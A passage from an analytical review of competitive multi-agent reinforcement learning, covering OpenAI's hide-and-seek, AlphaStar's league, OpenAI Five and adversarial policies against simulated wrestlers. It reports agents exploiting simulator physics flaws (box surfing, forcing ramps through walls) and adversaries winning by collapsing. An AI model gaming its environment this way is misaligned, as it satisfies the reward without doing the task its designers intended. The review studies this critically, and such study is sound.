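Variety between games was just as important. In the full experiment, features such as the layout and the number of agents changed from one game to the next. When Baker and colleagues reduced this variation, fewer stages appeared, and in the most restricted setting the agents got through only two of the six. In some of the simpler settings, the hiders just ran away, carrying a box as a shield. An agent that always meets the same layout can do well with one memorised routine, whereas changing layouts favour skills that work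 in many places. So some of the new challenges came from a random generator that the designers had written, as well as from the opponents.

The last requirement concerns the value function, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. Training strengthens actions that turn out better than this estimate. In the main experiment, the value function received information about everything in the arena, including objects and opponents hidden from the agent being trained. When it received only what the agent could see, the agents did not progress past the third stage. A hider inside a fort can't see whether a seeker is fetching a ramp, so an estimate based on the hider's view alone may not separate good decisions from luck. The policy itself never used the hidden information, and the agents could play without the value function after training.

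*Visual Hide and Seek* (2019) describes a related game in which the hider learned more about its surroundings when the researchers gave it a handicap. A hider that was too strong could escape without learning much about what it saw. This agrees with the second claim of the thesis, that the new task must be suitably difficult, but here the researchers set the difficulty by choosing the players' abilities.

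### Objects, rules and flaws in the physics

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by learning programs, describes an early version of the game in which the arena had no boundary. The hiders used their head start to grab a wall, then ran backwards for ever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. They always won. The six stages appeared only after the designers put walls around the arena and added the penalty for leaving it.

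In the unbounded version, competition produced an unbeatable strategy almost at once, so the agents had nothing more to learn. The designers found this uninteresting and changed the rules. The agents invented the later strategies without instruction, but the designers had already rejected at least one game in which the agents wouldn't have invented them.

Much of the later sequence also depends on which objects are in the arena. Hiders can build forts because boxes block the view and can be locked in place. Seekers can climb a fort only because the arena has a ramp, and the ramp defence works only because a team can't undo the other team's locks. Baker and colleagues found that seemingly minor changes could greatly increase the amount of training needed, such as giving each agent its own lock instead of one that the whole team could undo, or changing the minimum number of long boxes.

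They also tested a simpler arena with a room in one corner, where the agents went through four stages, ending with ramp defence. Fewer objects and a simpler layout gave the agents fewer strategies to discover, as one would expect if more complex arenas lead to longer sequences of stages.

Still, the designers did not know the whole sequence in advance. Baker told Quanta Magazine that box surfing surprised the team. In a variant of the game where the aim was to protect food, Baker and colleagues expected the agents to build a fort around it, but a different strategy emerged. Even in a small world, the designers could not reliably predict which of the possible strategies competition would select, which is good support for the weak version of the thesis.

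Box surfing, the fifth stage, is a more doubtful achievement than it looks, because it depends on a flaw in the simulated physics. OpenAI lists it among the ways agents exploit an environment. According to the team's explanation, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, the simulator lets an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it is touching the ground. An agent on top of a box can therefore grab the box and push itself along, taking the box with it, which a person standing on a crate can't do. The sixth stage depends on the same flaw, since it is only a defence against box surfing.

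The hiders found flaws too. They could force a ramp through the wall by pushing it into a corner of the arena at the right angle, which put it out of the seekers' reach. Dharna and colleagues treat both tricks as failures to solve the task as the designers intended. But whether a trick obeys real physics hardly matters to the question of whether competition produces novelty. The seekers still discovered something about their world that its builders didn't know. The flaw matters more for transfer, because a skill that depends on an error in one simulator will fail anywhere without that error.

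Baker and colleagues call their arena's strategy space "inherently bounded" and think it probably won't go beyond the six stages they found. They present the work as a proof of concept and released the code so that others could extend it. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, the process is at most finitely open-ended. Adding more objects might make the sequence longer, but somebody would have to keep adding them, which is another form of the "problem problem".

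### Competition compared with curiosity

The experiment offers one test of the fifth claim, that competition is necessary. Baker and colleagues also trained agents with intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations instead of for winning. One of their methods counts how often the agent has been in each state. In a common form of this method, the *N*th visit to a state earns 1/√*N*, so the first visit earns 1, the fourth ½ and the hundredth 0.1. The agent has to keep reaching new states to keep its reward up.

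The results depend on what counts as a state. When the state included only the positions of the boxes, the agent could earn rewards by moving them somewhere new. It learned to move them, but without apparent purpose. When the state included everything that a hide-and-seek agent could observe, the agent had many other ways to reach new states, and it interacted less with the boxes. OpenAI concluded from this that, as environments grow larger, competition should become the better method for producing skills that people would recognise as useful.

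As with novelty search, the comparison suggests only that competing against a rival helps identify which differences matter. But the curious agents had nobody to hide from and no reason to build a shelter, so judging both groups by whether their behaviour looks like human construction favours the group whose game rewards hiding. The prediction about larger environments also extrapolates from a few settings in one arena.

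The experiment also doesn't include a task-setter, such as a program that gives the agent increasingly difficult building tasks, so it can't show that agents need a rival to learn these skills. It shows that competition worked better than the forms of curiosity the researchers tried, judged by what they considered interesting.

### Did the skills transfer?

Baker and colleagues went further than most work on self-play by testing the agents outside the game. They designed five tasks:

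- **Object counting:** the agent stays in one place while objects move to the left or right, and has to report how many went each way.
- **Lock and return:** it must find a box, lock it and go back to where it started.
- **Sequential lock:** it must lock several boxes in the right order, which it has to discover.
- **Construction from a blueprint:** it must move boxes onto marked sites.
- **Shelter construction:** it must build a shelter around a fixed cylinder.

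The first three tasks mainly test memory, and the other two test how well agents handle objects. Baker and colleagues did not expect the hide-and-seek agents to do the tasks immediately, so they trained them further on each one. They compared these agents with agents first trained with a curiosity reward and agents trained from scratch.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks: lock and return, sequential lock, and construction from a blueprint. They were slightly worse than the curious agents at object counting. On shelter construction, they reached the same final score as agents trained from scratch but learned slightly more slowly. OpenAI says that pretraining on the game "does not drastically improve performance or convergence time".

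The shelter task gave the most telling result. The agents had played hundreds of millions of episodes of a game in which hiders protect themselves by building shelters, but they had no advantage over beginners when they had to build one around a cylinder. What they had learned about building was evidently tied to the situation in which they learned it.

A further test suggests that the small gains came from training before any tool use. Baker and colleagues took policies from different stages of the game and trained each on the same tasks. On the two construction tasks, a policy from before any tool use did about as well as policies from later stages. If learning to build forts and use ramps had taught the agents general skills with objects, the later policies should have done better. Policies from early in training were best at object counting, an ability that was later lost. More competition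 therefore seems to have replaced some general abilities that were no longer useful for winning, rather than only adding new ones.

Baker and colleagues suspect that the gains come from learned features, the ways the network encodes its surroundings, rather than from learned skills. An agent that has played any amount of hide-and-seek can probably already represent where the walls and boxes are, which would help on several tasks. OpenAI describes the skills themselves as "entangled and difficult to fine-tune" and hopes that more varied environments will separate them. That is plausible, but the separation would then depend on the variety of environments, since competition did not produce it in this one.

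Quanta Magazine's subtitle for its report on the experiment described strategies "that could transfer to the real world", a claim the tests do not support. The people it interviewed were more careful. Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, said that the agents behaved in a humanlike way but that it was unclear whether they organised their knowledge like humans. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist who was not involved, asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to enable them to deal with situations they have never met. The five tasks suggest that the hide-and-seek agents are much closer to being fitted to one niche.

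### Reproductions and later versions

In *SRL* (2023), Mei, Fu and colleagues present a system for running reinforcement learning on thousands of processors, and use it for the most faithful reproduction of the hide-and-seek experiment. With the same environment, network and training settings as Baker and colleagues, they again obtained the first four stages, up to five times faster. They also tried to run the experiment on existing open-source systems, but none could handle training on that scale. Yi Wu worked on both papers, so the reproduction is not fully independent, but it makes it unlikely that the first four stages were an accident of OpenAI's private software. Box surfing and surf defence remain untested by this reproduction.

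Mei and colleagues then doubled the size of the play area without lengthening the episodes, so the agents had to search further for objects in the same preparation time. With the same computing resources, the agents took almost twice as long to reach the ramp defence. Using more than 15,000 processor cores halved that time, but Mei and colleagues do not report any new stage from the larger arena.

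An independent replication attempt had more trouble. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, gave the agents the ability to fly, which made ramps pointless. Their seekers learned to chase and their hiders learned to block doors and windows. But the researchers directly rewarded the hiders for this tool use, with a reward for each opening they closed, and trained them on four hand-designed levels of difficulty. Without those levels, the hiders learned only to run away.

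That does not refute the original result, because the run without levels lasted only 3.3 million steps, far too few to show whether competition alone would eventually have been enough. Kamal and colleagues present their hiders as faster learners because they built shelters after 2.3 million steps, compared with about 25 million in the original. But the original figure counts episodes of 240 steps each, or about 6 billion steps. Their agents may have learned from far less experience because of the extra help.

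Another way to help agents learn is to change where games begin, without changing the reward. In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out that self-play gives agents stronger opponents but still starts every game from the beginning. Their example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player scores only by winning *n* rounds in a row, and the game ends the first time that player fails to win. If both players choose at random, the chance of a score is (1/3)<sup>*n*</sup>, or one in 59,049 for ten rounds.

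Suppose instead that training begins just before the last round. The first player then wins one time in three, and both players soon learn what that position is worth. Next they start one round earlier, using the learned value as the reward for winning that round, and so on back to the beginning. The experience needed now grows in proportion to *n* instead of 3<sup>*n*</sup>.

In a real game nobody knows the best order in advance, so the algorithm saves positions that the agents have visited and favors those whose estimated value is changing quickly or on which the two players' estimates disagree. In hide-and-seek, these include positions where a hider is already near a box while the hiders are learning to build. In the simpler arena with the corner room, the algorithm produced all four stages with half the experience that ordinary self-play needed.

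Halving the training needed is a useful gain, though much smaller than the one in rock-paper-scissors. It bears on the claim that competition produces new tasks of the right difficulty. The opponents did set suitable tasks, since ordinary self-play eventually reached the same result, but adding a simple rule for choosing starting positions produced better ones. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the rule would work without competition.

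The newest version, *AgentGarten* (2026), uses a pretrained model to run both a hider and a seeker. They see the arena only through generated images and act by writing short programs. Their networks do not change during the experiment, but after each round of five games, each side reviews what happened and writes down lessons for the next. The hider built a shelter within 20 games (by round 4), and the seeker used a ramp to climb a wall within 50 (by round 10).

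The abstract of *AgentGarten* presents this large drop from 25 million and 100 million episodes as a gain in learning efficiency, but the body of the paper rightly warns against reading the numbers as a ratio. The 2019 agents began with random networks and had to learn even how to move, whereas the pretrained model had already been trained on a vast amount of text about walls, ramps and tools. That text may well have included descriptions of the OpenAI experiment, which had been public for years. If so, the model might have known both strategies before its first game and only needed to learn how to carry them out.

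The experiment also has no comparison in which the same agents practise without a rival. The closest is four other worlds where the agents used the same method of writing down lessons but did not compete with each other. Two cars that had to swap ends of a one-lane bridge cut their time from 71 to 41 seconds over four rounds. Two dogs herding sheep went from getting three sheep into the pen to getting all four in. A wheel loader moving rocks in a quarry scored 30, 0, 30 and then 90.9 out of 100. The agents improved in all four worlds without an opponent, though some of this may be luck because each round had only one episode.

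## The StarCraft league: keeping competition from going in circles

The hide-and-seek agents' skills accumulated, but in many other games a strategy that beats the latest opponent loses to an older one, so agents can keep winning without getting any stronger. DeepMind tried to avoid this by training its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, in a league of varied opponents, and in 2019 the program reached the highest rank of human players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) also reports tests with parts of the system left out, which are more informative about the thesis than the final ranking.

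### Rock-paper-scissors with and without a memory

Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by repeatedly finding the best response to its own latest version. It keeps cycling from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Yet each version always beats the one before it, so someone who compared only consecutive versions would think the program was constantly improving.

Suppose the program saves every version and trains against all of them equally, a method that game theorists call fictitious play. A win counts +1 and a loss −1. If two choices are equally good, the program takes the one it did not pick most recently.

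| Saved versions (rock, paper, scissors) | Average score of rock | Average score of paper | Average score of scissors | Next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | Paper |
| 1, 1, 0 | −1/2 | +1/2 | 0 | Paper |
| 1, 2, 0 | −2/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 | Scissors |
| 1, 2, 1 | −1/4 | 0 | +1/4 | Scissors |
| 1, 2, 2 | 0 | −1/5 | +1/5 | Scissors |
| 1, 2, 3 | +1/6 | −1/3 | +1/6 | Rock |

The program still switches, from now on in runs of three, but the collection of saved versions becomes more and more balanced. After 96 saves, it contains 31 rocks, 32 papers and 33 scissors, and the best response to it gains only 1/96 of a point per game on average. Vinyals and colleagues note that the mixture of saved versions approaches a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game. The newest version still plays only rock, paper or scissors, so an opponent who knows its choice can beat it.

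### Where skill adds up and where it circles

Most games lie somewhere between rock-paper-scissors and a pure contest of skill. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that any symmetric zero-sum game splits into a transitive part, where skill adds up, and a cyclic part. If φ(*v*, *w*) is agent *v*'s advantage over agent *w*, then

φ(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*) + *c*(*v*, *w*),

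where *f* is a rating and *c* is the cyclic part, which averages zero for every agent over all its opponents. Suppose agents A, B and C have ratings of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the cyclic part gives B an extra 0.3 against A, C an extra 0.3 against B, and A an extra 0.3 against C. Then B beats A by 0.4 and C beats B by 0.4, but A beats C by 0.1, even though A has the lowest rating. If the cyclic part were only 0.1, C would beat A by 0.1 and there would be no circle.

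Self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its previous version also beats all the earlier ones. This is safe when differences in rating outweigh the cyclic part of the game, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. When they do not, the game is non-transitive, and an Elo rating cannot show this because it assigns each player only a single number.

The split between transitive and cyclic parts of a game also affects whether competition is necessary. In a purely transitive game, the same agent is best against every opponent, so an agent has the same things to learn whichever opponent it faces. An evenly matched rival still helps, because an agent learns almost nothing from beating a much weaker one, but a series of tests of increasing difficulty might work as well. In the cyclic part, different opponents pose different problems, so rivals are most useful in strongly cyclic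 games, where progress is least likely to accumulate.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested several training methods on Colonel Blotto, a highly cyclic game in which each player divides a fixed army among several battlefields. Methods that trained new agents against a mixture of stored ones did far better than self-play. The best method encouraged each agent to play to its strengths and ignore its weaknesses, so the population became a set of specialists.

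*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy are typically shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the amount of circling among strategies of about the same skill, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. There are few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone, but many ways to be mediocre, so the shape is widest in the middle.

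The cycles in the middle can be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies. In their construction, each strategy has a number, which it encodes in the pattern of its first stones. The two strategies read each other's numbers and look up in a shared table which of them should win, and the other plays to lose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a very long cycle. Nobody would play Go like this, so the proof shows that such cycles exist, but not that a learner would get caught in one.

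Czarnecki and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on small games such as noughts and crosses and Connect Four. For each game they prepared about 1,000 players of varying strength and started with a small population of the weakest. At each step they replaced the oldest member with the weakest available player that could beat the population on average. Small populations went round in circles. Once the population exceeded a critical size, it reached the best player in almost every experiment. In an artificial game where players beat one another only in circles, no population was large enough to stop the circling.

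This is good evidence that playing against stored opponents can stop competition from going in circles in many ordinary games. It shows little about where new strategies come from, because the procedure only selected players from an existing list. If the spinning top is the right picture, the result also counts against unlimited growth, since the top narrows to a point at the highest level of skill.

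### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. They act at the same time and see only what their own units can see. Each player controls one of three "races", Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies. A game lasts about ten minutes, and at each step AlphaStar has roughly 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions.

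In such a game it is hard to discover a new strategy by trial and error. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, so training steers it away from aircraft. It would find out that aircraft are useful only if it happened to carry out a precise plan over thousands of steps. The footballer that Leibo and colleagues use to illustrate "exploration by exploitation" could learn more easily, because kicks to the weaker side already scored now and then.

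Vinyals and colleagues therefore began with imitation, training a network to predict the actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then refined it on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200 on StarCraft's own scale. Every agent in the league started as a copy of this network. During reinforcement learning, the agents were penalized for departing from the original network's choices, and the main agents sometimes earned an extra reward for following a build order from a human game.

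During training, the system regularly saved frozen copies of the agents and added them to the league as permanent opponents. The agents had three roles.

| Role | Number | Opponents | Return to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | 35% current main agents; 50% all stored players; 15% old main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Never |
| Main exploiters | 3 | Current main agents, or sometimes older versions if the current ones are too strong | Whenever a copy joins the league |
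| League exploiters | 6 | All stored players | One time in four when a copy joins the league |

Only the main agents had to be good players in general. A main exploiter had to find a way to beat the current main agents. Once it won more than 70% of its games against all three, or ran out of time, a copy joined the league and the exploiter started again. League exploiters similarly looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. An exploiter's strategy might be easy to counter, but the main agents first had to learn the counter.

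The league also had to decide how often each stored player should appear. Ordinary fictitious play gives them all an equal chance, which wastes many games on opponents that the agent always beats. AlphaStar used "prioritised" fictitious self-play instead. If agent A wins a fraction *x*<sub>B</sub> of its games against stored player B, the chance that its next opponent is B is

*P*(B) = *f*(*x*<sub>B</sub>) / Σ<sub>C</sub> *f*(*x*<sub>C</sub>), with *f*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)<sup>*p*</sup>,

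where the sum runs over all stored players C, and a larger *p* concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Take *p* = 2 and three opponents that A beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so A meets them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of its games.

This matters most when a single exploiter joins a large league. Suppose A beats 899 stored players 95% of the time but the exploiter only 10% of the time. If every opponent were equally likely, A would meet the exploiter about once in 900 games, and losing to it would barely affect A's overall results. With *p* = 2, the exploiter's weight is 0.81 and the others' weights add up to about 2.25, so A meets the exploiter in 26% of its games.

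The rule gives the most weight to opponents that A never beats, and A may learn nothing from them. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, Vinyals and colleagues therefore used the weight *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest for even matches. In the example with three opponents, the shares become 18%, 50% and 32%. The designers had to balance choosing opponents that prevent circling against choosing opponents of suitable difficulty.

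The league's emphasis on hard opponents is almost the opposite of Balduzzi and colleagues' advice to ignore weaknesses. They wanted a strong population, in which another specialist can cover an agent's weakness, whereas DeepMind wanted a single agent for each race that could play alone against people.

### Scale and result

The twelve agents trained for 44 days, each with 16,000 games running at once, and produced almost 900 stored players. The final agents then played anonymously on Battle.net, StarCraft's official online service, with limits on how fast they could act. They reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, above 99.8% of ranked human players. The agents trained only by imitation averaged 3,699, above 84% of players.

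Several checks suggest that the main agents did not circle much. Vinyals and colleagues calculated which mixture of stored players was hardest to exploit at each point in training, and it consisted mostly of recent ones. The main agents also beat a growing share of 17 test opponents that each followed a particular strategy and took no part in the league. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Part of this gap arises because the league had more exploiters than main agents, but the gap also suggests that the circling was mainly among the exploiters.

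The human opponents on Battle.net did not know they were playing AlphaStar, so they could not study its habits. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings do not measure how well it would perform against someone who played it repeatedly. This matters because even weak opponents have beaten very strong self-play programs at Go.

### What happened without the exploiters

To see which parts of the system mattered, Vinyals and colleagues trained versions with some of them missing. These comparisons, called ablations, used one map, one race and 10<sup>10</sup> steps of training. The full system trained for 44 days at 50,000 steps a second, or about 1.9 × 10<sup>11</sup> steps, so the ablations were roughly a twentieth as long. The ratings come from games against a fixed set of test opponents, on a scale where a bot that does nothing has 0. The paper's Elo formula uses *e* where the usual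 one uses 10, so a given lead implies a lower chance of winning than it would in chess.

With only main agents in the league, their rating was 1540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. Vinyals and colleagues also compared whole leagues by letting each one field its best mixture of players. On this measure, performance rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

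The ratings are better evidence than the group results, because a league with exploiters has a wider choice of players and should do well as a group even if its main agents are no better. But the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, which may have favoured agents that had practised against league exploiters. Exploiters also use a lot of computing power. Nine of the twelve agents in the full league were there only to find weaknesses in others, and the ablation does not show how much the main agents would have gained from using that computing power instead.

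In a second comparison, Vinyals and colleagues left out the exploiters and varied how they chose the main agents' opponents. To measure forgetting, they recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, the hardest most often | 1273 | 70% |
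| Latest version only | 1519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half hardest past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Plain self-play was rated only 21 points below the best method. But its lowest win rate was under 50%, so on average some earlier version beat the current one more often than it lost. The rating barely reflects this weakness. Training on past versions alone prevented the forgetting but produced much weaker agents than plain self-play, at least in runs of this length. The mixture was best on both measures, which supports the idea that agents need a strong current rival to improve and older ones to keep what they have learned.

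The limit on how fast agents could act also affected what they learned. Agents played worse when they were allowed to act faster, with the rating falling from 1540 to 1411 when the limit was doubled and to 1392 when it was removed. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents focused on fine control of units instead of learning a variety of strategies. If so, competition led the agents to the easiest way to win, and a limit that the designers had imposed for fairness pushed them towards strategy.

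### Where AlphaStar's strategies came from

The largest differences came from the use of human games.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitation network | 1400 |
| The same, with building orders from human games | 1540 |

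StarCraft's own "very easy" bot has a rating of 418 on this scale, and its "elite" bot 603. The agent that learned from competition alone was much weaker than the game's easiest bot. Starting from imitation helped enormously, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points if nothing kept the agent close to human play. It added 464 points with the penalty, and 604 with both the penalty and the building orders.

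This is a serious problem for the claim that competition is what drives discovery. Agents with and without human data all had opponents that improved along with them, but the agent without human data lacked a set of strategies good enough to be worth refining. Even the exploiters depended on human play, because they started from the imitation network and repeatedly returned to it. Variations on human strategy could probably expose many of the weaknesses they found.

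A defender of the thesis could fairly object that the run without human data was too short, since box surfing in hide-and-seek also appeared only very late. The ablation doesn't rule out that competition alone would eventually have produced a good StarCraft player, but it shows that the league did not remove the need for human examples within an amount of training that was ample for agents that had them.

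Competition raised the agents' average rating from about 3,700 to about 6,050, which imitation had failed to do even with expert games to copy. But the last stage of imitation used winning games by players rated above 6,200, and only the Protoss agent finished above that rating. The league improved a poor copy of expert play to roughly the level of those experts. This is impressive refinement, but it is weaker evidence of open-ended discovery than the title of grandmaster suggests.

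### OpenAI Five: no human games, but many rewards

At about the same time, OpenAI built a program for another complex video game, Dota 2, and trained it without imitation. In Dota 2, each player controls a "hero", and two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program, OpenAI Five, learned the game over ten months. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none.

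OpenAI Five trained without a league or exploiters, playing the latest version of itself in 80% of its games and an older version in the other 20%. Each time the current version beat an older one, the older one became less likely to be chosen again, so these games concentrated on old opponents that were still difficult. Berner and colleagues included them to stop the agent from forgetting how to play against a wide variety of opponents. The success of this simple method shows that a league is not always necessary.

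The agent learned nothing from recordings of human play, except that the system drew on human games when it randomised which items the heroes bought in training. Human knowledge came in through the rewards instead. At the start of the project, the team listed events that players generally consider good or bad and gave each of them a value:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 |
| Destroying a barracks | +6 |
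| Gaining 1,000 gold | +6 |
| The hero's death | −1 |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 |

The reward values of all events except winning shrank as a game went on. To keep the game zero-sum, the system also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own. An agent with such rewards gets feedback on its actions during the game, rather than only at the end, after 45 minutes and about 20,000 decisions.

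Berner and colleagues tested whether the agent could learn without this help. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which random play is rated 0 and a player rated about 8.3 points above an opponent wins 80% of games. In a small experiment with rewards based only on winning and losing, the agent reached 155. It learned much more slowly than with the detailed rewards, but it consistently beat a bot with hand-written rules, which was rated about 100. The version that beat the world champions was rated 254, after far more training.

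So competition with no human examples and no intermediate rewards can lead to competent play in a complex game. This supports the thesis more than AlphaStar's rating of 149 does. Differences between the games may partly explain the contrast. In Dota 2, each side has a steady stream of computer-controlled soldiers who march on the enemy base whatever the players do, which may help even badly played games end with a winner, as the dice do in backgammon.

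Even with the detailed rewards, OpenAI Five developed habits that playing against opponents did not correct. The agents tended to move as a group of five and fight whoever they met, which brought quick rewards but gave up resources elsewhere on the map. The team introduced the penalty for being in the wrong area to break this habit, though a later test suggested that it made little difference. The agents also learned early on to avoid Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, because they always lost to him, and they did not try again once they were strong enough to win. The designers fixed this by giving Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, so that he was sometimes easy to kill. In theory, an opponent's progress should have made the agents reconsider such habits, but in these cases the designers had to change the task.

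After the match against OG, OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days to see whether people could find and exploit weaknesses. The program won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or about 99% excluding the 3,140 games that the humans abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times. Czarnecki and colleagues cite exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five as an example of the weaknesses that self-play can leave.

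The evidence on stalling is mixed. After the main project, the team trained a new agent from scratch with the final version of the software. It took two months and about a fifth of the computing power, won more than 98% of its games against the original OpenAI Five, and was still improving when the team stopped. The original had therefore plateaued well below what was possible, even though it had always faced an opponent as strong as itself. The new agent's rating against a fixed set of opponents fell when it began to use a sword that enemies can pick up if its owner dies. The rating rose again only when the team repeated the training with the sword banned.

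### One game at a time

Neither project reports a test of its agents on a different game. AlphaStar needed a separate main agent for each race. The makers of StarCraft changed the set of official maps a few weeks before the test on Battle.net, and DeepMind had the agents play only on the four maps that remained instead of retraining them. Vinyals and colleagues argue that their training methods, rather than the agents, are general. They add that the imitation stage is useful only in fields with a large supply of human examples.

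OpenAI Five could play 17 of the 117 heroes in Dota 2. In a short experiment, training with 80 heroes was about 20% slower than with 17, so the method could probably have covered most of the game, but only with more training on the other heroes. Whenever the game or the software changed, the team had to adapt the network by hand and continue training, which it did more than twenty times in ten months. Berner and colleagues expect that their approach can master any zero-sum game between two teams that computers can simulate on a large enough scale. This would produce a separate specialist for each game, whereas the thesis depends on skills that carry over from one game to another.

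Circling remained a problem after AlphaStar. *A-PSRO* (2023) presents another method for training a population of strategies. It describes real games as a mixture of transitive and cyclic parts, and notes that algorithms that improve a strategy in small steps often stagnate in the cyclic part. The new method still aims for a Nash equilibrium, where no player has a reason to change strategy, so a league that worked perfectly would end the competition unless someone changed the game.

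Czarnecki and colleagues point out that their argument for varied opponents applies equally to a single learner with no opponents. Such a learner should train in varied environments, so that it cannot improve in one by getting worse in another. If variety is what prevents circling, it could come from a program that generates different environments, not only from rivals.

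## Wrestlers and Go programs that weak opponents can beat

AlphaStar's league used exploiters to find an agent's weaknesses while it was still training. Other researchers have attacked finished self-play agents in much the same way, first simulated wrestlers and footballers, then a superhuman Go program. These attacks test whether a long competitive curriculum makes an agent competent even at its own game.

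### Simulated sumo and football

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, argue that self-play gives agents a "perfect curriculum". They tested this on physical skills using four games in MuJoCo, the simulator later used for hide-and-seek. The players were humanoids with 17 controllable joints or four-legged "ants" with eight.

| Game | Aim |
|---|---|
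| Run to Goal | Reach the far side before the opponent, who is running the other way |
| You Shall Not Pass | A runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it |
| Sumo | Knock the opponent over or push it out of the ring |
| Kick and Defend | A penalty kick against a goalkeeper |

A win earned 1,000 points and a loss cost 1,000. A humanoid that can't stand up will almost never win by luck, so the agents also received an exploration reward at first, for such things as staying upright and moving towards the goal. At each step the total reward was

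*r* = α*s* + (1 − α)*R*,

where *s* is the exploration reward and *R* is the reward for the result, which is zero until the last step. The weight α fell steadily from 1 to 0 over roughly the first 10–15% of training.

After that, agents were rewarded only for the result. Blockers learned to raise a hand, and runners learned to duck under it. Wrestlers adopted a stable stance and head-butted each other. In one run, a wrestler charged and its opponent stepped aside at the edge of the ring. Agents that kept the exploration reward throughout learned duller habits, such as standing in the middle of the ring, and usually lost to agents that didn't keep it. This is also good evidence for the weak version of the thesis.

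The curriculum failed when agents in Run to Goal trained only against their opponent's latest version. One agent pulled ahead early and the other never recovered, so the new tasks were no longer at a useful difficulty. Including older opponents helped. In humanoid sumo, an agent trained only against the latest version won 25% of its games against agents trained with other choices of opponent, while an agent whose opponents came from the more recent half of its history won 63%.

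Another problem was that very long training made agents good against their own opponent but not against opponents from a different training run. Bansal and colleagues reduced this problem by training three policies together in a pool, which made the humanoids stronger but barely helped the ants.

They also tested whether wrestling skill transfers. They put a humanoid wrestler alone in the ring and pushed it with a simulated wind, which it had never encountered in training. The wrestler had 50 steps to settle, then received a push every 50 steps, and each push faded by 10% per step. For comparison, they pushed a humanoid that had learned only to walk. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps.

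| Force of the push | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrestler: average steps before falling | 372 | 327 | 247 | 181 | 123 |
| Walker: average steps before falling | 179 | 139 | 116 | 103 | 95 |

The wrestler was clearly steadier than the walker, which is a more encouraging result than the shelter-building test in hide-and-seek. But sumo is mostly staying upright while being pushed, so the new task was very close to the old one, and the walker had no practice at being pushed. A better comparison would have been a humanoid trained to withstand random pushes without an opponent, to show whether the wrestler needed a rival or only needed to be pushed.

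### Winning by lying down

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) trained new opponents to beat the agents that Bansal and colleagues had published. An adversarial policy, or adversary, is trained only to make a particular opponent, the victim, perform badly. The victim's policy stays frozen, so the adversary can treat the victim as part of the environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning to look for a best response. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the 680 million to 1.36 billion steps for which the victims had trained.

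In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary collapsed into a contorted position near its starting point and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. Under the original rules, a fallen blocker would have earned nothing, but the runner would still have lost 1,000 points, so the runner failed at the task it had trained for.

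The attack was much less reliable in sumo. A wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. The adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, which was worse than normal opponents did.

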